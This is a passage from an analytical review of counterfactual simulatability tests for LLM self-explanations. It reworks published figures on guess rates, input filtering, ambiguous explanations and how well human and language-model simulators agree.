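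In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth separate these effects with three measures. The *guess rate* is the share of inputs for which the simulator considers an answer inferable. *Selective accuracy* is the share of correct predictions among those inputs, which is what simulation precision measures. *Overall accuracy* is the share of correct predictions among all inputs, counting declined inputs as errors. It equals the guess rate times selective accuracy.

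| Simulator | Guess rate | Selective accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| B | 100% | 70% | 70% |

Overall accuracy puts B ahead, but it is no fairer, because declining a yes-or-no question earns nothing while guessing blindly earns half a point on average.

The scoring rule has a large effect on the simulatability gain, which Hong and Roth calculate from overall accuracy. GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations gave their stronger simulator a gain of 14.9 points on the questions GPT-4 had written. The higher guess rate alone would have produced 13 of those points. If the simulator had tossed a coin for every question it declined to answer, its accuracy would have been about 78% without the explanation and 85% with it, a gain of 7 points. For the weaker simulator, the same assumption cuts the gain from 33 points to 16.

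A reader who can answer more questions after seeing an explanation has learned something if their willingness to answer reflects knowledge. Results from the human participants in the same study give some reason to doubt that it does. Participants had to answer every question and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but their accuracy rose by only two points. If they had been free to decline when unsure, they would probably have declined much less often after reading the explanations, and their overall accuracy would have risen far more.

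Simulators can also disagree about whether an answer follows from the explanation. Chen and colleagues describe a model that answers that a monkey would not outlive a human, and explains that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators considered the counterfactual question "Can turtles outlive sharks?" simulatable, since the explanation shows that the model compares lifespans. Others disagreed because the explanation gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks. The instruction to judge entailment was meant to reduce such disagreements. A simulator who takes the more generous view keeps more questions, including some whose answers depend on information missing from the explanation, such as the lifespan the target model would give for a turtle.

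The share of inputs kept also differs between datasets. With both generators mixed, 78.5% of the inputs on the preference data were simulatable, compared with 58.7% on StrategyQA. Counting the unsimulatable inputs as misses would lower average precision to roughly 70% on the preference data and 47% on StrategyQA, widening the gap from nine points to about 23. That rule would be too harsh, but precision alone doesn't show that the explanations allowed predictions on a much smaller share of the StrategyQA inputs.

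Simulation generality measures how varied the kept inputs are, not how many there are. An explanation that covers two very different questions out of ten can have high generality and a precision of 100%. If an explanation covers none of the questions, its precision is undefined because the denominator is zero, and the average excludes it. Reporting the guess rate next to precision would reveal both cases.

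### Free-text answers

Declining to answer takes a different form when the target model writes free text, because nobody can predict a whole summary word for word. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore call an input simulatable if the explanation narrows down the possible outputs, and count a prediction as correct to the extent that the actual output contains what the explanation led the reader to expect. They tested news summaries and answers to medical questions from a Taiwanese health website. The procedure is as follows:

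1. The target model, GPT-4 Turbo in the main study, writes an output and an explanation.
2. GPT-4 Turbo writes three counterfactual inputs for each explanation.
3. It also splits the explanation into short units of information, such as "key event" or "persistent nasal discharge".
4. Annotators check whether the units appear in each counterfactual input. An input stays only if it contains all of them.
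5. For the inputs that stay, annotators check which units appear in the target model's output.

Precision on one input is then

precision = (number of units found in the output) ÷ (number of units in the explanation)

For news, the same units are used to decide whether to keep an input and to measure precision. If an explanation mentions quotations and the new article contains some, the summary should include them. A medical answer doesn't need to repeat the patient's symptoms, so for medical inputs GPT-4 Turbo sorts the units into patient information, which is used to decide whether to keep an input, and suggestions, which are used to measure precision.

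| Result | News summaries | Medical suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations split correctly | 25 of 26 (96%) | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| Simulatable inputs | 74 of 76 (97%) | 52 of 90 (58%) |
| Precision, chain-of-thought | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, post-hoc | 0.89 | 0.59 |

(The total of 76 doesn't match the breakdown in the appendix, which lists 74 news inputs with every unit and four with most of them. With 78 as the total, the simulatable share is 95%.)

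Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that language models describe their own behaviour better in tasks that depend on a skill, such as summarizing, than in tasks that depend on knowledge. Their results fit this, but the way they chose and scored inputs could explain much of the difference.

The news score has no baseline, so a precision of 0.81 or 0.89 may largely reflect what summaries usually contain. The prompt told the target model to keep its explanations abstract and said that specific ones would be heavily penalized. A sample explanation in the prompt recommends starting with the subject's key decision or action, then covering the factors behind the event's success and the major outcomes. Many news articles contain such things and most competent summaries mention them, so a reader could have expected them without any explanation.

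The medical score has the opposite problem, because an input can pass the filter when the explanation no longer determines the advice. In an example from the paper, someone with occasional chest pain during exercise might be told to warm up properly and train less hard. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might recommend stopping the supplement. This input would pass because it still includes the original symptom, and the sensible new advice would count as a miss.

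Errors in splitting the medical explanations also make the filter less accurate. Of the 13 faulty splits, eight left out a detail, four contained a wrong unit and one did both. A missing symptom makes the filter too lenient, while a wrong one can make it too strict. For example, GPT-4 Turbo recorded "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom, although the explanation had given it as a possible cause.

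To check the scoring, Limpijankit and colleagues had the model answer the counterfactual inputs with the original explanation included in the prompt, and precision was 1.00. They conclude that the low medical scores come from the model's departures from its explanations and not from the evaluation. The check shows that the scoring recognizes an output that follows the explanation, but it provides little evidence about the filter's accuracy. A model given the explanation can repeat its suggestions whether or not they suit the new patient, including any that GPT-4 Turbo sorted wrongly.

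Requiring every unit also excludes more inputs for detailed explanations, which commit the model to more. Of the 38 medical inputs that failed, 37 contained between 40% and 79% of the units. If each unit had an independent 90% chance of appearing in an input, 73% of inputs would pass when the explanation has three units, but only 43% when it has eight.

In a larger automated run, GPT-4 Turbo replaced the annotators, with whom it had agreed reasonably well. The target models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each combination of task, model and explanation type started with 50 explanations and 250 inputs. Of those inputs, between 153 and 193 were kept for news, and between 55 and 122 for medical suggestions. As few as 24 of the 50 medical explanations had any simulatable input, so the others contributed nothing to the score.

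Precision in this run ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for news and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medical suggestions. On the medical task, post-hoc explanations had higher precision than chain-of-thought explanations for all three models, by 10 to 19 points. More counterfactual inputs were also kept for the post-hoc explanations with each model (110 against 69 for Llama). The two types of explanation were therefore tested on different sets of inputs, which may account for some of the difference in precision.

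### Plausible and nearby inputs

Some filters use only the input, so they can run before the simulator does. A plausibility filter removes inputs such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause at 40 or later, but it also means that features that go together in reality will change together in the test. If every executive in the remaining set earns a high salary, the experimenter can't tell whether the target model responded to the job or to the salary. An explanation that cites the job will predict the answers well even if only the salary mattered. Including an executive who earns $3,000 a month would separate the two, although the target model might then react to the oddity of the case.

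Counterfactuals can also be selected by their distance from the original input. Mayne and colleagues allow at most two features to differ. To choose this limit, they tested maximums of one, three and five features, using Qwen3-32B as the target model, four simulators, and 500 pairs from each of six datasets. NSG fell each time the maximum rose. Distance itself probably affects NSG somewhat more than this comparison suggests, because the sets with a higher maximum also include closer pairs.

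They take the result to mean that an explanation describes how the model decides on inputs close to the one explained. This seems right, since an explanation that names the two decisive facts about one patient need not mention a third that would only matter for a very different patient. But it also makes an NSG hard to interpret without the distance at which the researchers measured it. If a model's explanations score 35% on cases two features away, they may not be as useful further out. The ranking of models might also change with distance, which the experiment could not test because it used a single target model.

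Distance is easy to define for records in a table but harder for ordinary questions. Hong and Roth counted the words that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn the original question into the new one, relative to length. Scalar adjustments, such as changing "all" to "some", were the closest at 0.18. Contextualized questions, which add facts to the original, averaged 1.26, yet they changed the target model's answer less often than scalar adjustments did. A filter that keeps only questions with similar wording would discard many that the model answers the same way as the original.

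### Oversampling the target model's errors

Many test questions have a correct answer, which a capable simulator can often give. If the target model is right 90% of the time, a simulator that always gives the correct answer will score 90% without any information about the target model.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* deals with this by choosing test inputs so that the target model got half of them wrong, as Hase and Bansal had done with human participants. The target models classify texts, for example by the emotion they express. The simulator sees a description of the task and, in most conditions, examples of the target model's predictions or explanations. It then predicts the target model's labels for new texts. A simulator that always gives the correct label therefore scores 50%. To score 70%, it must reproduce at least 40% of the target model's errors, because matching every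 correct answer yields only 50 points and the other 20 have to come from the texts the target model got wrong.

The paper recommends oversampling errors in general, which is good advice for comparing explanations. But the resulting score does not measure how well someone would predict the model in ordinary use. A simulator that predicts 95% of the target model's correct answers and 40% of its errors scores 67.5% on the balanced set, but 89.5% on a natural sample in which the target model is right 90% of the time. Reporting accuracy separately for correct answers and errors would let readers calculate either figure. This kind of balancing isn't possible for moral dilemmas and other questions without a correct answer.

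An experimenter can also select inputs that are hard for the simulator. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses training data in which the target model's behaviour differs from what the simulator would otherwise predict, so that the simulator has to rely on the written reasoning. This makes sense for training, but selecting test inputs the same way could make the results badly misleading. If a test included only inputs that the simulator had predicted incorrectly without the explanation, baseline accuracy would be zero and no explanation could lower it. Even an empty explanation would appear to help if the simulator's guesses varied, because some would be right on the second attempt.

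### Changed and unchanged answers

The mix of changed and unchanged answers may matter more than any of these filters. On a yes-or-no task, a simulator can ignore both the explanation and the new question and repeat the target model's first answer. If 80% of the kept inputs leave that answer unchanged, the simulator will be right 80% of the time.

More generally, if u is the share of inputs with an unchanged answer,

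accuracy = u × (accuracy on unchanged answers) + (1 − u) × (accuracy on changed answers)

A hypothetical simulator copies the first answer when it has no explanation. With the explanation, it correctly predicts 95% of the unchanged answers and 50% of the changed ones. The table shows its scores on three sets of inputs that differ only in u.

| Unchanged answers | Baseline accuracy (copying) | Accuracy with the explanation | Gain in points | NSG |
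|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 72.5% | +22.5 | 45% |
| 80% | 80% | 86.0% | +6.0 | 30% |
| 95% | 95% | 92.75% | −2.25 | −45% |

The explanation is equally informative in every row, but it looks very helpful in the first row and harmful in the last. Normalizing the gain doesn't fix this.

Copying would score about 65% on Hong and Roth's contextualized questions and 47% on their presupposition flips, so differences between the two sets in baseline accuracy and gain are hard to interpret without these figures.

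Mayne and colleagues balance their inputs by the labels recorded in the dataset, such as whether a patient really had heart disease. Starting from one record, their algorithm alternately adds neighbours with a different label and neighbours with the same label until it has a group of ten. It skips records with too few neighbours or too uneven a mix of labels. Balancing the labels prevents a group from consisting only of healthy patients, but it doesn't control how often the target model changes its answer. A model that predicts "no heart disease" for everyone will never change its answer, even if the labels are balanced.

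The smallest target model, Qwen3-0.6B, chooses the same class for almost every record in a dataset, so copying its first answer should predict its other answers very well. But the simulators predicted only 66% of its answers correctly without explanations and 70% with them. The model's NSG of 11% therefore measures an improvement over the simulators' rather poor predictions without explanations. Copying the first answer would probably have beaten the simulators in both conditions.

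One remedy is to choose inputs so that the target model's answer changes on half of them. Hase and Bansal did this, and it lowers the score for copying the original answer to 50%. But the inputs then depend on the target model, so two models would be tested on different questions. For a model that rarely changes its answer, half the score would depend on a few unusual cases.

When comparing models, it seems better to give them all the same inputs and report accuracy on changed and unchanged answers separately, along with the score for copying. The 7,000 pairs that Mayne and colleagues collected would already allow this, because all 18 target models answered the same questions.

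## What an ambiguous explanation lets a simulator infer

Simulators given the same inputs can still read an explanation differently. In the study by Chen and colleagues, annotators disagreed about the turtle question even though they had all read the same comparison of monkey and human lifespans. Some took it as a method (find both lifespans and compare them) and others as two facts about monkeys and humans, and the text supports both readings.

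### What counts as following from an explanation

Along with their entailment instruction, Chen and colleagues required annotators to stick to the explanation wherever it was relevant and to fill any gaps with human common knowledge. These rules discourage loose guessing, but they don't settle the turtle question. An annotator who reads the explanation as a method can supply the missing lifespans and reach an answer, but one who reads it as two facts has no gap to fill.

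The worked examples in their StrategyQA prompt for language-model simulators are also inconsistent about when a simulator should guess. If the target model's output states that citrus trees can grow in Ulaanbaatar, the simulator should decline to guess whether palm trees can. If the output states that The Hague is in the Netherlands and that the Netherlands borders the North Sea, the simulator should predict "yes" to "Is Amsterdam near the North Sea?" That doesn't follow, since a city can be far from its country's coast. The prompt's test is whether the earlier answer "directly helps you guess" the next one, with no mention of entailment, which is a looser standard than the one for people.

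Even a strict entailment rule would leave some disagreement. In natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, annotators often differ. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) traces much of this to the sentences themselves. A word may have several senses, for example, or a conclusion may be likely without being certain. GPT-4's explanation about the BLT has the second problem. If people in Morocco seldom eat pork, pork belly is probably hard to find in Casablanca, but a careful annotator could deny that this follows.

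### Whose knowledge fills the gaps

The chopsticks example depends on the common knowledge that pigs are omnivores. Chen and colleagues point out that a target model which doesn't believe this could answer "no" for pigs without contradicting its explanation. Under their rule, the simulator predicts "yes" and the explanation loses a point. They accept this because probing the target model's knowledge for every counterfactual input would be slow and difficult.

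Whether the rule is fair depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it measures how well people can anticipate the model, the miss should count, because the reader formed a wrong expectation whatever the cause. If it measures faithfulness, counting the miss wrongly marks the explanation as unfaithful.

Mayne and colleagues make this objection with the example of the pea and the dollar bill. A simulator who knows that a dollar bill weighs about 1 gram, the same as the pea in the explanation, predicts that the two would balance. But if the target model believes that a bill weighs half a gram, it will answer "no" even though it compares weights the same way as before. The prediction then fails because of a factual belief that was not in the explanation, and the explanation may still be true.

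A simulator can fill some gaps in an explanation more safely than others. In the prompt's elephant example, the simulator accepts the target model's claim that an elephant weighs one pound, but uses common knowledge for a tiger's weight, 300 to 500 pounds. The target model's own figure for tigers could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without changing the result of the comparison. In the comparison of the pea and the bill, a small difference would change the result.

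An experimenter could often find out which kind of failure occurred by asking the target model how much a dollar bill weighs. Chen and colleagues similarly propose letting people ask the model follow-up questions. This would work best when a single fact is missing. It would be much harder for the medical suggestions that Limpijankit and colleagues studied, because the advice draws on much knowledge that the explanation leaves out.

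### Entailed answers and likely answers

Sometimes an explanation leaves out how much weight the target model gives each consideration. In one prompt from Mayne and colleagues, the target model predicted that a man in his forties did not have heart disease and listed five main factors: chest pain not typical of heart trouble, no angina during exercise, and normal blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar. In the counterfactual input, he has high blood pressure and borderline high cholesterol. The explanation doesn't indicate how many of the reassuring factors can disappear before the answer changes. A simulator who thinks the chest pain matters most will predict another "no", and one who weighs all five equally might predict a "yes".

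Mayne and colleagues ask the simulator for a forecast in this case, whereas under an entailment rule it would decline. Their prompt presents the target model as a doctor and asks how that doctor would assess the new patient, so the simulator has to give an answer.

A simulator can sometimes predict a model's answer even when the explanation doesn't entail it, and this can happen in two ways. In another example from Chen and colleagues, the target model explains that Marco Rubio is a Christian, and the new question is whether Barack Obama is one. The explanation implies nothing about Obama, so the simulator should decline to answer, although it could safely predict a "yes" from general knowledge. In the palm tree example, the explanation gives evidence about the answer without entailing it, because a model that believes citrus can grow in Ulaanbaatar, a city with extremely cold winters, may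 well believe the same of palm trees.

Forecasting therefore uses evidence that an entailment rule discards, but it also credits the explanation for predictions the simulator could have made without it. Subtracting a baseline can remove that credit. Entailment seems the safer instruction when a study has no baseline, as in the work of Chen and colleagues, and forecasting seems more informative when a study has one.

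Researchers don't always keep the two questions apart. In their bank marketing prompt, Mayne and colleagues first tell the simulator to predict another analyst's behaviour, but then ask what outcome "you" would predict for the new applicant. Better wording may not fix this. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, explicitly instructing a language model to simulate the target model did not bring its predictions closer to the target's answers.

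### How people used the explanations

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth asked participants to make forecasts and write down how they arrived at each one. They describe four patterns in these reasons.

Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion participants could apply to the new question. One participant read that programmes such as the National School Lunch Program provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and concluded that few students in the United States are guaranteed lunch at school. Even in this successful case, the participant had to infer how many students qualify, since "eligible" doesn't indicate the number.

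When participants had already guessed correctly that a nearly identical question would get the same answer, the explanation could only confirm their guess. One participant noted that the explanation gave "further information" about a zoo in Washington that has no harbor seals.

Other explanations didn't address the condition that had changed. The participant who was puzzled by the phrase "if all conditions align" was trying to predict whether the model would still answer that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800. Under an entailment rule, the participant could have declined to make a prediction.

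In the last pattern, persuasive details with no bearing on the model's next answer led some participants to abandon a correct first guess. Hong and Roth quote one participant who reasoned that the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, "so police officers will be judged dangerous". Unless the explanation named police officers, this participant assumed that police work was one of those jobs, much as other readers assume that pigs are omnivores. It can be hard to tell a distracting detail from a gap that the reader filled wrongly.

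Hong and Roth give no counts, so we can't tell how often each problem occurred. The study's guidelines may have shaped the reasons people wrote. The guidelines gave "same conditions, same answer" as a typical line of reasoning and encouraged participants to quote the explanation, and both habits appear among the four patterns. They also described the explanation as covering the robot's reasoning for the follow-up question, when the model had written it for the original one. A participant who believed this would have had good reason to read too much into the explanation.

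### Explanations that mislead every simulator

An ambiguous explanation leads simulators to different predictions. A misleading one can be perfectly clear, and leads them all to the same wrong prediction.

A clear explanation can therefore still be inaccurate, as an example from Mayne and colleagues shows. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had been there for less than three years, while Claude stressed her low salary and entry-level job given her age and education. In the counterfactual input, she had a postgraduate degree and had stayed for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five simulators predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation. All five were wrong when they received the other model's explanation,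 which was also clear but was not accurate for the model they were predicting.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict incorrectly after reading it. They report the rate for ten of their 18 target models, and it ranges from 5.8% to 15.1%. The table shows five of these models. Its last column gives a lower bound calculated from the other two.

| Target model | Average simulator error with explanation | All five simulators wrong | Simulators split (at least) |
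|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.5% | 15.1% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 29.9% | 12.9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.0% | 7.7% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.6% | 6.4% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.6% | 5.8% | 15% |

For GPT-5.2, unanimous failures account for 7.7 points of the 18-point average error. The other 10.3 points must come from pairs that only some simulators got wrong. At most four of the five simulators can be wrong on such a pair, so it adds at most 0.8 of an error to the average. If all five predicted every pair, they must have split on at least 10.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 13%, of the pairs. For all five models in the table, splits were more common than unanimous failures.

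The unanimous failures are still far too frequent to be coincidence. If five simulators each erred independently on 18% of pairs, all five would be wrong on only about 0.02% of pairs.

The explanation may not be what misled the simulators, because the definition doesn't require them to have been right without it. They may share a mistaken assumption about patients or employees that the explanation didn't correct. A stricter count would include only pairs on which most simulators were right before they read the explanation and all were wrong afterwards. The rates of 6% to 15% are best read as an upper limit on how often explanations turned all five simulators from right to wrong.

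GPT-5.2 reversed its choice in the self-driving car dilemma when the four men and four women traded places, which is a convincing case of misdirection. In the full transcripts, though, the phrase "not taking active measures" comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which reversed its choice in the same way. GPT-5.2 wrote that staying on the current trajectory is generally preferable to swerving, and that pedestrians deserve strong protection even when they cross illegally. Both models' explanations imply that the car should drive straight on in both versions, because only the genders differ.

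Each model answered each input only once, so part of this reversal could be chance. On another dilemma, GPT-5.2's explanation was that it was choosing "arbitrarily" because the instructions required a choice. That explanation may be entirely faithful, and a reader who believes it will expect the next answer to be unpredictable. The test still requires a prediction, and a wrong one counts against the explanation. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest sampling several answers from both the target model and the simulator, then comparing how often each answer occurs.

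They also looked for the changes that most often accompany unanimous failures, using a relative risk:

relative risk = (share of highly misleading explanations when a feature changed) ÷ (share when it did not)

In the breast cancer records, the figure for radiation therapy was 1.83, possibly because radiation can count in either direction. It lowers the risk of recurrence, but doctors tend to give it to patients whose risk is higher. An explanation for one patient may not show which way the target model will count it for the next. In the census records, race, sex and age had values of about 1, so the misleading explanations there don't seem to come mainly from the hidden influence of these attributes.

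### Measuring ambiguity by disagreement

If ambiguity leads simulators to different predictions, their disagreement can serve as a measure of it. One simple formula is Gini impurity:

impurity = 1 − (p² + q²)

Here p and q are the shares of simulators that predict "yes" and "no". With five simulators, the impurity is 0 if they all agree, 0.32 if they split four to one, and 0.48 if they split three to two.

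*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses this measure for a related task, in which 13 language models and several people sort texts into categories. The models disagreed with each other much more on texts that the people also disagreed about. In the studies with more reliable human coding, the models' agreement with a person also fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. This suggests that disagreement between models often reflects ambiguity in the texts, not just noise.

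*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) comes closer to the prediction test. It scores a policy by how much raters, who may be people or language models, disagree when they apply it to a set of cases. This is meant to catch policies that sound decisive but that people apply differently, which a rating of the wording alone could miss. The same method would suit explanations, with counterfactual inputs as the cases. The score depends on the raters and cases, so a fair comparison would need the same raters and similar cases for each explanation.

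Simulators can also disagree because of differences between them, such as when one knows less about heart disease. Measuring impurity with and without the explanation would help to separate this from disagreement caused by the explanation. An explanation has introduced an ambiguity if it turns agreement into a three-to-two split. If it instead turns a four-to-one split into a unanimous prediction, it has made the model's behaviour seem clearer, whether or not the prediction is correct.

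An explanation can be ambiguous because it names the right things but not how they are related. *Would this change your answer?* tested a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused. But a language-model judge found that they explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the prompt edits that changed the behaviour, so the simulator had to guess the link for the rest.

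The same work includes a much clearer explanation. Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range of possible results for a short piece of code that picks a random number. According to the explanation, the model had relied on the parameter names "max" and "min" instead of working through the arithmetic, and renaming them "a" and "b" should prevent the error. Renaming them reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

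## How far human and language-model simulators agree

People are slow and expensive simulators, so most recent prediction tests use language models instead. The scores then measure how useful an explanation is to a language model, and they apply to human readers only if people would make similar predictions. Researchers have checked this by comparing individual judgements from people and models and, less often, by comparing how much explanations help each.

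### Agreement beyond chance

Two simulators who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins will still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose a person and a language model make the same prediction on 60% of questions, and each predicts "yes" half the time. By chance, both would predict "yes" on 25% of questions and "no" on another 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.2.

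The same 60% agreement can also be worse than chance. If both simulators answer "yes" 80% of the time, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions by chance, and kappa is −0.25. Raw agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each simulator gave each answer.

### Individual judgements

Chen and colleagues calculated kappa for their two datasets, and Limpijankit and colleagues did so for news summaries and medical suggestions. In the GPT-4 column, the values for summaries and medical suggestions are for GPT-4 Turbo.

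| Task | Two people | A person and GPT-4 | A person and GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.339 |
| Stanford Human Preference | 0.265 | 0.296 | 0.058 |
| News summaries | 0.54 | 0.61 | – |
| Medical suggestions | 0.74 | 0.65 | – |

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can stand in for human simulators. On the preference data, it agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other, which the researchers take as a sign that GPT-4's judgements are less noisy.

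People also agreed least on the preference data. Annotators could give one of two answers ("yes" or "no", or a choice between two responses) or decline. If they declined about a fifth of the inputs and used the two answers equally often, a kappa of 0.265 means two people made the same judgement only about 53% of the time.

When people agree so little, matching another person is an easy standard. In a simple model, every question has one right judgement, the two labels are equally common, and each person errs at random on some of the questions. A simulator that always made the right judgement would then have a kappa with each person equal to the square root of the kappa between two people. That is about 0.51 on the preference data and 0.71 on StrategyQA, well above GPT-4's 0.296 and 0.486. Real annotators also disagree about what follows from an explanation, but a simulator could still be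 as good as another person and far from the best possible. Comparing GPT-4 with the majority view of several people would be a more demanding test.

Behind the averages from Limpijankit and colleagues, agreement varied considerably between the three students who annotated each task. For news summaries, the kappas between pairs of students were 0.35, 0.57 and 0.71, and the same student was in both of the lower pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's kappas with the other two students were 0.64 and 0.71. Its apparent lead over people on this task therefore comes from one student who often disagreed with the others. On medical suggestions, the students agreed closely, with kappas from 0.73 to 0.76, while GPT-4 Turbo's kappas with them ranged from 0.54 to 0.74.

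The figures for pairs of students also rest on little data. For each task and explanation type, all three students annotated only three explanations in common, each with three counterfactual inputs, so one difficult explanation could change the result noticeably.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth report raw agreement between people and two language-model simulators. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker simulator, made the same prediction as people on an average of 60.1% of questions without explanations and 59.1% with them. GPT-4.1 matched people on only 56.6% in both conditions. If people and simulators each answered "yes" half the time, these figures would correspond to kappas of about 0.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.13 for GPT-4.1.

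People's wrong predictions may account for much of this apparently poor agreement. A simulator that always predicted the target model's answer correctly would agree with people only as often as people were right. The table gives both the agreement rate and people's accuracy, in percent, for predictions made without explanations.

| Question set | People's accuracy | People's agreement with GPT-3.5 Turbo | People's agreement with GPT-4.1 |
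|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 53.1 | 56 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46 | 46.9 | 44 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 61.2 | 64 |
| Presupposition flip | 36 | 34.7 | 34 |
| Lexical substitution | 76 | 73.5 | 60 |
| Scalar adjustment | 82 | 73.5 | 72 |
| Contextualization | 76 | 77.6 | 66 |

Language models agreed with people more often where people predicted more accurately. On presupposition flips, people were right only 36% of the time, so a language model would have had to make many of the same mistakes to agree with them more often. Those mistakes would have made it a less accurate predictor but a better substitute for human simulators.

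At least one of the agreement figures is doubtful. With explanations, GPT-4.1 reportedly matched people's answers on 48% of the contextualized questions. People got 82% of these questions right, and GPT-4.1 got about 83% right over the full question set. Two simulators with those accuracies must agree on at least 65% of yes-or-no questions. Either GPT-4.1 did much worse on the 50 questions that people also answered, or the 48% figure is wrong.

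Levels of agreement between people and language models are not directly comparable across the three studies, because the simulators did different tasks. Chen and colleagues asked whether an answer follows from an explanation. Limpijankit and colleagues asked whether a unit such as "persistent nasal discharge" appears in a text. Their annotators could read the target model's output and did not have to predict it, so a high kappa in that study means that GPT-4 Turbo finds information in a text about as reliably as a student does. Only Hong and Roth asked people to predict an answer they had not seen, the task that matters most for tests of simulatability gain.

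### How much explanations help people

Even if human and language-model simulators agree on most individual predictions, explanations could improve their accuracy by different amounts. Two simulators that agree on 90% of yes-or-no questions can still differ in accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. If they agree this often both with and without explanations, their gains can differ by up to 20 points. Mayne and colleagues measured gains of only 3.8 to 10.8 points, so agreement would have to be very high to guarantee that people gain a similar amount. Measuring people's gain directly is more informative.

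Hong and Roth's 28 participants correctly predicted 61.4% of GPT-4's answers without explanations and 63.4% with them. They write in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for both people and language models.

The paper gives no margin of error for the human gain, but a rough one can be worked out from the number of predictions. With 100 predictions for each of the seven question sets, people made 700 in each phase. Treating the two phases as independent samples gives

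standard error = √(0.614 × 0.386 ÷ 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 ÷ 700) ≈ 0.026

The 95% interval is then 2.0 ± 5.1 points, or roughly −3 to +7. The agreement figures suggest there may have been only about 50 predictions per set, in which case the interval is roughly −5 to +9.

This calculation may overstate the uncertainty, because the same people answered the same questions twice. On a yes-or-no question, every changed prediction either corrects an error or introduces one. With 700 pairs of predictions, a two-point gain is distinguishable from zero only if people changed fewer than about 7% of their predictions, for example by correcting 32 errors and making 18 new ones. But the pairs came from only 28 people and 50 original questions, so the result is less certain than it would be with 700 independent pairs.

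The data are therefore compatible with a modest benefit, no benefit or slight harm. Accuracy rose on five question sets, stayed the same on one and fell on another, so "consistently" is too strong for the human results. Elsewhere in the paper, Hong and Roth describe the improvements as "modest and uneven" and acknowledge that the small sample limits their power to detect small effects. If people changed a fifth of their predictions, a study would need about 4,000 pairs of predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points.

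Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, much more than their accuracy did. Under the guidelines, a rating of 1 meant that a participant could only guess, so it should correspond to about a 50% chance of being right. If 5 means certainty and the steps in between are equal, average confidence rose from about 78% to 92%, while accuracy remained just above 60%. The conversion is crude, but the explanations seem to have made people overconfident, or more so than before.

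Part of the increase may have other causes. No comparison group answered in the second phase without the explanations, so a second look at the question may have raised confidence. The guidelines' misleading description of the explanation could also have led people to trust it too much.

The language models gained far more than people did, averaging about 15 to 32 points depending on the simulator and type of explanation. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, since only the language models could decline to guess. The table therefore treats each refusal to guess as a coin toss, as before. It covers GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations, averaged over the seven question sets. The figures for people cover both types of explanation.

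| Simulator | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 63% | 2 |
| GPT-4.1, with coin tosses | 72% | 79% | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with coin tosses | 68% | 81% | 13 |

Without the coin tosses, the two language models would gain 16 and 30 points, so more than half of their advantage over people disappears when they have to answer every question. GPT-4.1's remaining gain is near the upper end of the wider margin of error for people, so the study provides only weak evidence that people benefited less than GPT-4.1 did. The language models also answered many more questions than the 50 given to people.

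### A second test with people and a language model

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) also compared people with a language model on the same questions. The benchmark contains yes-or-no questions about unusual situations, on topics such as hiring decisions and harmful requests. The simulator receives ten similar questions with the target model's answers and, in most conditions, an explanation of each answer, then estimates how likely the target model is to say "yes" to a new question. Ten people each spent 40 hours making these predictions, on 1,848 prompts across five topics. The target was a small open model, and GPT-4 was the language-model simulator.

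The four types of explanation were the target model's own reasoning, a similar question that received a different answer, and two kinds of list showing influential words. Averaged over the five topics, none clearly improved predictions by either people or GPT-4. Mills and colleagues regard this as evidence that GPT-4 gives results consistent with human ones. But the evidence is weak, since two tests with wide margins of error can easily both fail to find an effect.

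Results for individual topics were less consistent. On hiring decisions, the target model's reasoning and the lists of influential words helped people but made no difference to GPT-4. GPT-4 had little room to improve there because its predictions without explanations were already very close to the target model's behaviour. It also predicted better than people on almost all topics and with almost all types of explanation.

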